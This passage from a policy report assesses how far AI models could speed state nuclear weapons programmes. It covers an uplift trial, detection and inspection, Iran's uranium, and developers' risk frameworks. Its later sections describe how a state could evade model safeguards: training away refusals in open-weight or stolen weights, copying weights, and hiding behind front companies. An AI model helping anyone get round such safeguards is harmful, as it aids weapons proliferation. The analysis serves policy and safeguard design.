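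Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that models have much of this know-how to supply. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* gives her view that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that a model which never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. This is a good argument about secret design details, but it applies less to help with making parts, running equipment or finding faults, because the relevant engineering is largely civilian and the state's own engineers can supply the missing data. For example, a model can notice that two of a team's measurements contradict each other without having read any secret documents.

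### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The nearest thing to a direct measurement of practical uplift comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. Some could use large language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

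Access to a model made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the core tasks. Of the novices with a model, 5.2 percent completed them, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, or about four people compared with five. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with a model and 55.3 percent without, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks gives an estimate that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit.

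The trial is good evidence that answering questions about laboratory work is different from enabling somebody to do it, which supports the general argument about tacit knowledge. Developers should therefore be careful about treating a high score on written questions as proof of practical help. However, so few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion.

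The novices' results are very weak evidence of how much a model could help a state's nuclear engineers. Experienced engineers are better than novices at describing a failed experiment and at spotting a wrong answer. They can also give a model better data, try several of its suggestions and keep working for years, whereas the novices had only weeks. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and teams can now use systems that work through long technical tasks instead of answering one question at a time.

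These differences could also reduce uplift, because experienced engineers are more likely to find a good answer without the model. A fair trial would compare two competent teams on the same unfamiliar engineering problem, one with AI and one without, for long enough that both could learn from their failures. No published trial has measured uplift to a competent nuclear team in this way.

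## Would AI help a secret weapons programme outrun detection?

The time an AI adviser saves matters most to a government trying to finish a weapon before others stop it. Such a government also needs to avoid attention, which foreign experts can attract. The IAEA eventually reported on the former Soviet scientist who had taught Iran's engineers, but an AI model running on a programme's own computers would leave no such trail. AI might therefore make secret work faster and harder to detect, although inspectors and intelligence agencies can use AI too.

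### What outsiders can see

The IAEA mainly watches nuclear material. Its inspectors check records, seal containers and review camera footage at the sites a state has declared. Some governments also use satellites and intercepted communications, and often share what they find with the agency. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concluded that these methods could verify declared stocks with high confidence, but that a state might still produce material at a site it had not declared.

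Watching nuclear material makes sense because every route to a weapon requires it, and its production is usually easier to notice than weaponization. Allison and Herzog point out that better simulation lets a team avoid some of the physical testing that outsiders might observe, so AI could make weaponization slightly harder to notice.

Even production can be hard to find. In an abstract reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative, Kemp warned that the properties of centrifuges make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect. Sensors that detect traces of nuclear work in the environment could help, but Kemp's *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) found that nobody had deployed a robust system of such sensors. He blamed high costs, limited detectors and simple countermeasures, among other things.

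Montgomery is more optimistic. A hall full of centrifuges gives off heat, which probably led to the discovery of North Korea's secret enrichment site at Kangson. Centrifuges with 3-D printed parts would give off just as much. Purchases can also reveal a programme. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions pointed to centrifuges, and the samples it later gave the United States had traces of highly enriched uranium. However, Iraq also ordered tubes that aroused suspicion, and they turned out to be for rockets.

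### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

How much a state gains from better concealment depends on how it pursues the bomb. Vipin Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) distinguishes four strategies. A hedging state builds up its capability, often through a legal civilian programme, but puts off deciding whether to make a weapon. A sprinting state openly builds one as fast as it can. A hiding state works in secret and hopes to have a finished weapon before anyone can react. A state in sheltered pursuit works on a weapon while a powerful country protects or at least tolerates its programme.

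Most states that tried to build nuclear weapons in secret have failed. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article about Narang's later book, lists ten states that succeeded in building them. Six sprinted, three had shelter, and only South Africa hid. Switzer (2024) reports in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of the same book, that ten states tried to hide, so nine of them failed. Syria may have come closest to completing a secret plutonium reactor. Narang thinks it was within weeks of finishing when Israel bombed the building in 2007, though even with a finished reactor, Syria would still have been far from a weapon.

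South Africa's secrecy was also incomplete. Foreign observers discovered its test site in 1977, and the United States suspected that it had a weapons programme but knew little about its enrichment plant. A state can apparently succeed even if others suspect it, as long as they do not know how far it has got.

The count depends partly on how Narang sorts the cases. He lists North Korea as sheltered by China, but an earlier profile, IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), describes it as a secretive programme that succeeded. Switzer regards the theory as a rule of thumb rather than a statistically testable model. Still, hiding usually fails even if North Korea is counted among the secretive programmes.

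Narang explained in the IndraStra profile that a state forced to hide its weapons programme works less efficiently, which gives others more time to find it. AI could reduce this inefficiency. A small secret team cannot easily ask outside specialists for a second opinion, but it could ask a model without telling anyone else about the project.

Hiding may also become more common. Shaw (2022) explains in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book, that most states that might still seek weapons are too vulnerable to attack or sanctions to sprint, so those without a protector would have to hide. Narang expects hedgers and hiders to be the most important groups in the coming decades.

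A hedging state might gain the most from AI. It can enrich uranium openly under inspection and do its weaponization research in secret. If it finishes the research before diverting any material, other governments will have only as long to respond as it takes to enrich that material and assemble it into a weapon. The inspectors could do their job perfectly and still give much less warning than before.

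### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the contest between concealment and detection. They give proliferators a score, P, for their ability to avoid detection, and the international community a score, D, for its ability to detect them. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

RAI = P − D

They think detectors have a clear lead today, so they start P at 20 and D at 50, which puts the index at −30. The scores have no natural unit, and only the gap between them matters.

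P rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling of 120. The ceiling represents the limits that material and physics place on even the best advice. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. In the baseline, P initially doubles about every three years, while D gains 5 points in year 3 and another 4 in year 7. After t years:

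P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

The proliferators' score, P, catches up with the detectors' score, D, at 55 after about 6.3 years. The upgrade in year 7 raises D only to 59, and P is about 60 by then, so the proliferators stay ahead for the rest of the decade.

The next step turns the gap into a chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

Detection is almost certain at the starting value of −30, when proliferators trail by 30 points. Its probability falls to 55 percent when the scores are equal and to barely above 10 percent when proliferators lead by 20 points. Allison and Herzog set a minimum of 10 percent because they think monitoring always has some chance of uncovering a programme.

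They then assume that states start secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years across the whole world. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up the results over ten years, gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts. Nearly all of the risk comes after the crossover, which leaves about 3.7 years of the decade, so a shortcut gives the same answer:

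3.7 years × 0.05 attempts a year × 0.9 chance of escaping ≈ 0.17

If attempts occur independently, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16 percent.

The article prints the detection formula twice, with opposite signs in front of the index. Equation 2 has a minus sign, which would make detection almost impossible when detectors were far ahead and almost certain when they were far behind. Equation 5, the version used above, has the sign that fits the argument. The published results evidently come from equation 5, because equation 2 would give a baseline of about 0.3 instead of 0.17. One appendix repeats the wrong sign and another uses the right one, so this looks like a misprint that did not affect the results.

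### Faster AI and better detection

Allison and Herzog repeat the calculation with P doubling every 25 months and every 7 months. They also test a "moonshot" in detection, a heavy investment that raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. In a further test, the rate of attempts can rise from 0.05 a year towards 0.20 when proliferators are far ahead, because states that had held back might see an opportunity.

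The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

| Initial doubling time of P | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment in detection | Opportunity breeds attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| 25 months | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| 7 months | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

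Most of these numbers depend on how soon proliferators overtake detectors. With a 25-month doubling time, they overtake ordinary detectors after about 4.4 years, and with a 7-month doubling time, after about 1.1 years. Heavy investment in detection hardly helps in the fastest case because it delays the crossover by only about four months. If the rate of attempts stays at 0.05 a year, even faster AI could not add much, since ten years at a 90 percent chance of escaping detection would give only 0.45 expected undetected attempts.

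The near-zero result in the slowest case depends on the calculation stopping just before the proliferators would overtake detection. Heavy investment raises D to 82 by year 6, and P reaches that level about 10.3 years after the start. The investment therefore only postpones the risk, unless governments keep improving detection.

Opportunity causes the largest increase, raising the fastest case from 0.40 to 1.44. Heavy investment then reduces the total to 0.90, because it keeps the proliferators' lead smaller and so fewer states are tempted. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection could contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If AI improves very fast, they think governments would do better to restrict access to the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb.

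### What the numbers are worth

Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and its inputs are judgements. They base its doubling times on the spread of technologies such as 3-D printing, the growth of computing power and measures of general AI progress. None of these tracks how well a state can hide a nuclear programme, and an AI model could become twice as good at programming without making an enrichment plant any harder to find.

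The rate of attempts also has a weak basis. The paper assumes that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 a year in total. As a check, it counts four secret programmes uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of 0.06 a year. But this counts only programmes that somebody found, so the true rate may be higher.

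The model's detection curve is set to match an IAEA target of about 90 percent for detecting large diversions of nuclear material. That target applies to material the agency already monitors, but the model covers hidden programmes, which are harder to find. The formula also starts with a detection probability above 99.99 percent, which falls to 90 percent only once the detectors' lead has shrunk to about 5 points. Iraq hid most of a large programme for a decade, so it is probably too optimistic to assume that a secret attempt today would almost certainly fail.

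Allison and Herzog make the policy claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest cases, but this does not follow from their formula. In equation 5, this change lowers the maximum chance of escaping detection from 90 to 85 percent, so the risk can fall by only about 6 percent. In their appendix, they report that lowering the minimum from 25 to 5 percent raises the risk by about a quarter, which is closer to the formula.

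A more basic problem is that these figures count every undetected attempt as a success, although most of the post-1970 projects that Hymans counted failed. If undetected attempts succeeded at the 30 percent rate in his count, the baseline would fall from 0.17 to about 0.05. This correction is rough because AI might also help more programmes succeed, and some of the failures happened because outsiders intervened.

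Each attempt in the model also faces detection only once, while a real programme has to stay hidden for years. Suppose a programme has a 10 percent chance of being found in each year it runs. It would have a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years (0.9 to the power of ten), but a 59 percent chance of staying hidden for five. By shortening a programme, AI could therefore make it easier to keep secret even without improving its concealment, a benefit the model leaves out.

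Detection does not always stop a programme. Other governments knew about the North Korean and Pakistani programmes well before they produced weapons. Nine of the ten successful states on Narang's list did not depend on hiding, so a count of undetected attempts leaves out the routes that nearly all nuclear states took to the bomb. AI could help a state that is hard to attack or has a powerful protector even if other governments know about its programme.

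The model is therefore better for identifying which factors matter than for estimating the risk. It supports investing early in detection, because an upgrade helps most if it arrives before proliferators overtake detection efforts. It is not good evidence that they are about to do so.

### Does exposure restore the balance?

Montgomery thinks the contest tends to correct itself. He borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a system in which each side's response to the other limits overall change. When a new route to the bomb comes to light, governments act to close it. They strengthened export controls after Iraq's secret programme was discovered, and again after the Khan network was. The discoveries in Iraq also led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA broader inspection rights in states that accept it.

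Montgomery's best example is the Khan network. The centrifuges it sold all used the same parts, so investigators who recognised the parts in one shipment knew what to look for in others. He expects governments to respond similarly if AI or another new technology makes nuclear weapons significantly easier to build.

Allison and Herzog interpret the same history less optimistically. They agree that detection improved after Iraq and Khan, but emphasise that each improvement came only after a crisis revealed a failure. AI developers, by contrast, improve their products continuously for commercial reasons. Inspection agencies may take years to adopt a promising tool because of tight budgets, states' concerns about sovereignty and the need to validate new methods.

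The model cannot settle this dispute because it sets the dates of the detectors' upgrades in advance. In the fastest case, proliferators are far ahead by year 3, yet detectors gain only 5 points that year and 4 in year 7. If Montgomery is right, governments would respond to such a gap by spending more. A better model would let D rise faster after each discovery.

Montgomery's argument also doesn't cover programmes that stay hidden, because governments can only respond to a route they have discovered. Advice from a model on a local computer, unlike Khan's machine parts, leaves no shipments to trace. A programme would still have to buy equipment and run a plant, so exposure remains a strong check on production, but a much weaker one on weaponization research.

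### AI as a tool for inspectors

Inspectors already use AI to review surveillance footage. The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, far more than its staff could watch continuously. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a tool developed by the European Commission's scientists cut the number of events that inspectors had to examine closely over six months from 700 to 11. Inspectors trained the tool on footage to pick out periods when something relevant might have happened, but they still decide what the images show. The European Union's nuclear inspectors are now introducing it at sites across the EU.

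The figures come from the tool's developer, so an independent test of how many important events the tool misses would be more convincing. Such tools are also hard to build. Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues, from the European Commission, the IAEA and a Spanish university, mention the lack of ready-made models suited to this kind of footage.

AI can also help look for undeclared activities. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* describes how the IAEA uses AI to search satellite images and scientific publications for signs that a state's declaration is incomplete. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Early work on combining AI with thermal satellite images has shown some promise, although Allison and Herzog note that states deliberately disguise the signs it is meant to detect.

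AI has had mixed results in detecting secret nuclear work. Montgomery cites a study in which a machine-learning search of news articles for suspicious nuclear activity missed risks that were already known. A state could also use AI to fabricate documents or alter satellite images, which would waste analysts' time and make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Better public imagery also has a drawback, because it shows a government which kinds of building outsiders recognise.

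In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside specialists to discuss these uses. Its resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), concluded that AI was already making some work more efficient but could not replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state was complying. The participants were particularly concerned about language models that give plausible but false answers. A false alarm could lead to a serious accusation against a government, so inspectors have good reason to adopt these tools more slowly than a weapons programme might. The participants also recognised that states might misuse AI in enrichment and reprocessing.

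So far, AI has helped inspectors most clearly at declared sites, where they were already strongest. This makes it riskier for a state to divert material from a plant that the IAEA monitors, but it does little to reveal weaponization research in an ordinary laboratory, where AI advice is most likely to help a state that already has material. Even if AI helps inspectors and secret weapons programmes equally, the effects may therefore not cancel out.

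Inspectors also need access. North Korea expelled them in 2009, and as Georgia Tech explains, outsiders have since relied on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. Without seals and cameras, inspectors lose the continuous record they use to account for material, and they cannot fully reconstruct it later.

In a more recent example, the IAEA (2026) reported that Iran had declined in February to resume normal inspections, citing attacks and continued threats. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* put Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which inspectors should normally check every month. Without access, the agency had to use commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles moving regularly near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. AI could help analysts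 find such activity sooner, but they would still need inspectors to learn what the vehicles were carrying.

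## Which states could gain, and could developers' safeguards stop them?

Iran seems an obvious candidate for AI help because it has enriched uranium and keeps inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites. Other governments start from very different positions, and the same advice would help some much more than others. States fall roughly into four groups: nuclear-armed states; advanced industrial states that could build nuclear weapons but choose not to; partly equipped states that can produce fissile material (or nearly can) but have few experienced engineers; and unequipped states with neither the plants nor the engineers.

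### What AI adds for each group

The nine nuclear-armed states already know how to build a bomb, so AI can only help them improve their weapons or run their arsenals. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting listed eight uses of AI in a nuclear arsenal, including maintenance, early warning, war planning and advice to leaders. Only one of the eight was weapons research, which they thought carried less risk than advice to a leader deciding whether to launch. According to the meeting's report, AI could also help an attacker find hidden weapons, which might push their owner to launch them before they are destroyed.

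More speculatively, Allison and Herzog mention the possibility that AI could help nuclear-armed states develop a pure-fusion warhead. Today's hydrogen bombs need a fission explosion to set off the fusion, and a warhead that did without one would undermine controls based on fissile material.

Some of these nine states are more advanced than others. North Korea has far less test data than the United States, so its engineers might get more help from a general-purpose model than American designers would. But that help would improve an arsenal North Korea already has.

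Advanced industrial states such as Germany, the Netherlands and Japan lack nuclear weapons mainly because they have chosen not to build them. If one of them changed its mind, an AI model might save it some weeks or months. Even before then, the prospect of a shorter build could affect when it decides to start. A government that needs a year to build a weapon may feel it has to start early in a worsening crisis, while one that needs six months can wait longer to see whether the crisis passes. But its neighbours would have less warning if it did decide to build.

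Pakistan in the 1970s, Iraq in the 1980s and Iran for most of its enrichment programme were partly equipped states. Each had some capable scientists and a government that kept its nuclear programme going for years, but too few people with relevant experience.

Most countries are unequipped. Libya had money and a complete kit for an enrichment plant but could not find the staff to run it, and many poorer countries would have more trouble. If Kemp is right that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, good advice might help some of them begin. They would then need years to produce fissile material, and would become partly equipped states before they did.

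### Why partly equipped states might gain most

Advice is most valuable to a state that lacks knowledge an adviser can put into words, has engineers who can act on the answers, and has fissile material or a realistic way to make it. It is less valuable to nuclear-armed and advanced industrial states, which have the engineers but relatively little left to learn from a general adviser, and to unequipped states, which have a great deal to learn but can't do much with the answers.

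Suppose, as a rough comparison, that an AI adviser halves the time a programme loses to avoidable mistakes. Pakistan apparently lost about four years by switching to a stolen centrifuge design, so the adviser would have saved it two. Libya would have saved almost nothing. If a Japanese weapons programme lost four months to mistakes (an invented figure), it would save two.

Partly equipped states also have fewer good alternatives to an AI model. Japan can ask its own metallurgists difficult questions, but a government with few specialists has to train people abroad or bring in foreign experts, which is slow and may attract attention.

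One possible weakness of this argument is that a country short of engineers is often badly organised too. An AI adviser could not have protected Iraq's scientists from Hussein Kamel's deadlines, for example. If poor organisation is the usual problem, partly equipped states would gain much less from AI than their lack of knowledge suggests.

The group may also be very small. Whitlark and Mehta found 22 states that had operated enrichment or reprocessing plants without building weapons, but several of these are rich industrial countries and others have given up the capability. Iran is the clearest current example, though it fits imperfectly. The group would grow if enrichment spread to countries without a strong engineering base.

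The danger also depends on more than the time saved. A decision by Japan or South Korea to build weapons could change Asian politics more than saving a year in a programme that was going to succeed anyway. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argued that proliferation requires both willingness and opportunity. Allison and Herzog draw on this work and think AI mainly increases opportunity, so governments that had considered a bomb too complicated might come to see it as feasible. This could matter for partly equipped and unequipped states, but it would matter less for Germany or Japan, whose governments never doubted that they had the engineers.

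### Iran's uranium after the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which by the IAEA's yardstick was enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. That yardstick is the significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If all of Iran's stock were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten times that amount.

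Some of this uranium probably did not survive. In March 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed that a bit more than 200 kilograms remained in tunnels at Isfahan and some at Natanz. By the same calculation, 200 kilograms would be enough for nearly five weapons. Grossi told reporters in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still where it had been before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

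No inspector has been able to check. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it had lost track of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are unknown. This material matters because Iran has already done much of the separative work on some of it.

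Iran may also have an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018. After the agreement collapsed, the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges, so nobody outside Iran knows how many survive.

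None of this proves that Iran is making a bomb. In October 2026, even Israel did not claim that Iran was enriching uranium. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have seen no other declared facility. Also in September, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

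Whether inspectors return to Iran now depends on the war. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that no technical obstacle prevented their return. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would have no access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. The article also describes a fortified site that Iran is building quickly inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, studied satellite images of the site and thinks it may be for missiles but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose.

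### Does Iran lack knowledge or the decision to build?

American intelligence estimates suggest that Iran lacks little of the knowledge needed for a basic weapon. Before June 2025, intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a bomb. After the strikes that month, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change it, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*. Even under the earlier estimate, an AI adviser could save Iran only part of the three to six months.

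The later estimate is longer mainly because Iran lost its plants, but Iran may also have lost know-how because Israel has killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. Bulin's *Iranʼs ability to create nuclear weapons has not diminished, even despite war* lists these killings as a further factor and notes that not all official estimates agree. If the scientists left good records, an AI model could help younger colleagues use them, but it could not replace knowledge the scientists never wrote down.

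For most of the past two decades, political choice seems to have kept Iran from building a bomb more than ignorance has. According to the IAEA and Western governments, Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*). Iran later mastered enrichment, yet in June 2025 the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. No other country has enriched uranium to 60 percent without producing weapons. Iran stayed close to a bomb for years without building one, which is hard to explain as a technical failure.

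That choice may be changing. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader killed at the start of the 2026 war, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies believe that his son and successor, Mojtaba, is much more interested in having them, according to a New York Times report summarised in Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). But much of the intelligence on his views dates from before the war, and he has never publicly called for a bomb. He also approved a memorandum with the United States in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire one, though both sides have since broken the agreement.

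The kind of weapon Iran wants would affect how much it needs to learn. *مجتبى خامنئي أكثر ميلا لامتلاك وإنتاج أسلحة نووية متطورة من والده الراحل*, a fuller Arabic account of the same report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, says that officials in the last months of the Biden administration thought Iran was considering a crude weapon, perhaps like the Hiroshima bomb. The new leader reportedly sees less use in a crude weapon and favours a thermonuclear warhead small enough for a long-range missile.

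A thermonuclear warhead would be far harder to make than a crude bomb, and a lack of knowledge could become a serious constraint. An AI model could help with some of the work but could not supply test results, and a nuclear test would reveal the programme. If the report is right about the leader's preference, Iran has more to gain from AI than the estimates for a basic weapon suggest, but it also faces more problems that AI cannot solve.

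To build a weapon, Iran would also have to recover its uranium and enrich it further without provoking another attack. American officials told The New York Times that Iran had taken no steps to restart its programme. It had moved some centrifuges into a deeply buried complex known as Pickaxe Mountain, but the officials thought this was mainly to keep the machines out of reach of American bombs.

For a basic weapon, then, Iran's main constraints are probably its leaders' choice and the danger of attack. An AI adviser would have helped it much more in the 1990s, when its engineers were struggling with Khan's centrifuge. This narrows the case that partly equipped states could gain from AI, because advice helps them most while they are stuck and less once they have learned to do the work themselves.

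### How a government could get a model

A state that would gain from AI can get access by running an open-weight model, training its own, stealing the weights of a closed model, or using a closed model through accounts that hide the state's identity.

The simplest way for a state to get AI assistance is to run an open-weight model. A weapons programme can download the model once, run it on computers that are not connected to the internet, and train it further on the programme's own records. It can also train away the model's refusals. The developer cannot see any of this or withdraw the model. Large models need expensive chips, which export controls make harder for a country like Iran to buy, but a team of engineers needs far fewer chips to use a model than a company needs to train one.

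Only a few governments could train a model matching the best commercial ones, and those most able to do so, such as the United States and China, already have nuclear weapons. A government may also have influence over developers in its own country, and a company that refuses its own government may face pressure it would not face from a foreign customer. The Federation of American Scientists cites a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 as an example of what can happen when a company and its government disagree about military use.

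Theft is more plausible for states with good hackers or a spy inside the company. Model weights are files, so a thief can copy them, and the owner can't get the copies back. Many of the developer's safeguards wouldn't apply to a stolen copy. Classifiers that check questions and answers usually run as separate programs on the developer's computers, and account checks apply only to the developer's customers. The copy would keep the refusals trained into it, but a thief could remove them as easily as from an open-weight model.

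A state could buy access through a front company. Much of what a weapons programme needs to know about metals, machine tools or software looks like ordinary industrial work, so a developer might see nothing suspicious. But the state would be sending its engineers' problems to a foreign company that may keep records and work with its own government. That is a large risk for a secret programme to take for a slightly better model. The more a government values secrecy, the more likely it is to choose an open-weight model instead.

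### What a gap of months means

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones.

Suppose a weapons team has 24 months of work left, and a new closed model would let it work one and a half times as fast. With the model from the start, it would finish in 16 months. If it has to wait four months for an equally good open-weight model, it does four months of work at the old speed and the remaining 20 months of work in about 13.3 months. It finishes after 17.3 months. Keeping it away from the closed model has delayed it by about six weeks. In general:

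delay = gap × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

The delay cannot be longer than the four-month gap, however large the speed-up, even if models keep improving and the state always uses one that is four months out of date. Hymans found that successful projects took an average of seven years if launched before 1970 and 17 years if launched later, so four months is about 5 percent of the earlier average and 2 percent of the later one. It is a much larger share of the nine months to a year that American intelligence estimates for Iran, but most of Iran's remaining work probably involves moving, building and running things, which a better model would speed up only a little.

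The four-month figure describes general ability, and the gap could be wider for nuclear weapons work. Open-weight models might be worse at long engineering problems, or their developers might remove sensitive nuclear information from the training data. A government could make up for some of this with its own documents. The gap could also grow if leading developers stopped publishing weights, though any model a state had already downloaded would keep working. If an existing open-weight model already meets a programme's needs, the gap makes no difference to that programme.

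### Which model safeguards could still matter

Safeguards on AI models that stop an individual may do little to stop a government. Some others could matter a good deal against a government, even though they hardly affect individuals. The table compares these safeguards, assuming that open-weight models stay only months behind the leading closed models.

| Measure | Effect on an individual | Effect on a state |
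|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Stop many users who lack the skill to get round them | Little, because the state can use an open-weight model |
| Customer checks | Make repeated attempts harder and riskier | Make front accounts costlier and may expose a programme |
| Protecting the weights of a general model | Little, since few individuals could steal or run them | Preserve a lead of a few months |
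| Withholding specialised models and tools | Remove help that few individuals could use | Could deny help for years if no open equivalent exists |

Refusals and classifiers, including the classifier Anthropic built with the US government to recognise dangerous nuclear questions, mainly affect people who depend on a commercial chatbot. They may also inconvenience a state that uses front accounts, but they cannot restrict a model the state runs on its own computers.

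Besides blocking access, customer checks could help expose a secret weapons programme. A developer that knows who its customers are may notice that several seemingly unrelated companies share an owner or keep returning to the same unusual problem. It could then close the accounts or inform its government, which might learn about a programme that inspectors had missed. This depends on the developer telling weapons work apart from civilian engineering, and most suspicious patterns would probably have an innocent explanation. If the checks drive a secret programme to an open-weight model, the programme still loses access to the best model, but the developer loses the chance to detect it.

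The benefit of protecting a model's weights depends on what the model has learned. Thieves who steal an ordinary commercial model gain an advantage that open-weight models will match in a few months. A model trained on the results of nuclear tests would be far more valuable, because no open-weight developer has that data and other states could not easily recreate it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a model trained on an enrichment company's operating records.

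Weapons laboratories and enrichment companies may also build such models for their own work, and how well they protect those models would then matter more to nuclear proliferation than a chatbot's refusals. The plans Khan stole did not explain the designers' choices, but a thief who copied a model trained on a company's design files and fault reports might get many of those explanations too.

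## How do AI developers and laws classify nuclear capabilities today?

Large AI developers usually decide in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards. They choose categories of risk, set a threshold for each, and test new models against it. If a developer judges that a model has crossed a threshold, it adds safeguards such as classifiers, customer checks or better protection of the model's weights. The wording of a threshold shows whom the developer expects to misuse the model and affects what testers look for.

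Only one threshold covering nuclear weapons in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has named state weapons programmes. Anthropic introduced it in March 2025 and dropped it eleven months later. Most other thresholds describe amateurs or small groups, and the main laws largely do not specify the actor.

### OpenAI's first framework

The first version of the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2023), OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, grouped nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological weapons (together, CBRN). It made CBRN a tracked category, meaning one for which OpenAI regularly tests its models. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

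OpenAI set four levels of risk. At the low level, a model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. At the medium level, it gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, for example by supplying tacit knowledge or supplier details. At the high level, it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat. At the critical level, it could enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone create a known weapon, or carry out the whole engineering process once connected to equipment.

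OpenAI allowed itself to release a model that scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. A model that helped a government's physicists build a basic atomic bomb would apparently have scored medium, because the physicists are experts and the weapon is a known one. OpenAI considered the risk at this level limited because experts already know a lot and have reputations, which they presumably want to protect. That argument is stronger for a university chemist than for a government weapons scientist, whose employer wants the weapon.

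As early as 2023, the company called for drastic action if a model let people with basic training create such weapons. It emphasized biological and chemical weapons because their material requirements are less demanding.

### The move to a research category

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a new group of research categories, for risks that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. A tracked category must meet all five criteria, which the table lists alongside the reasons OpenAI gave that seem relevant to each.

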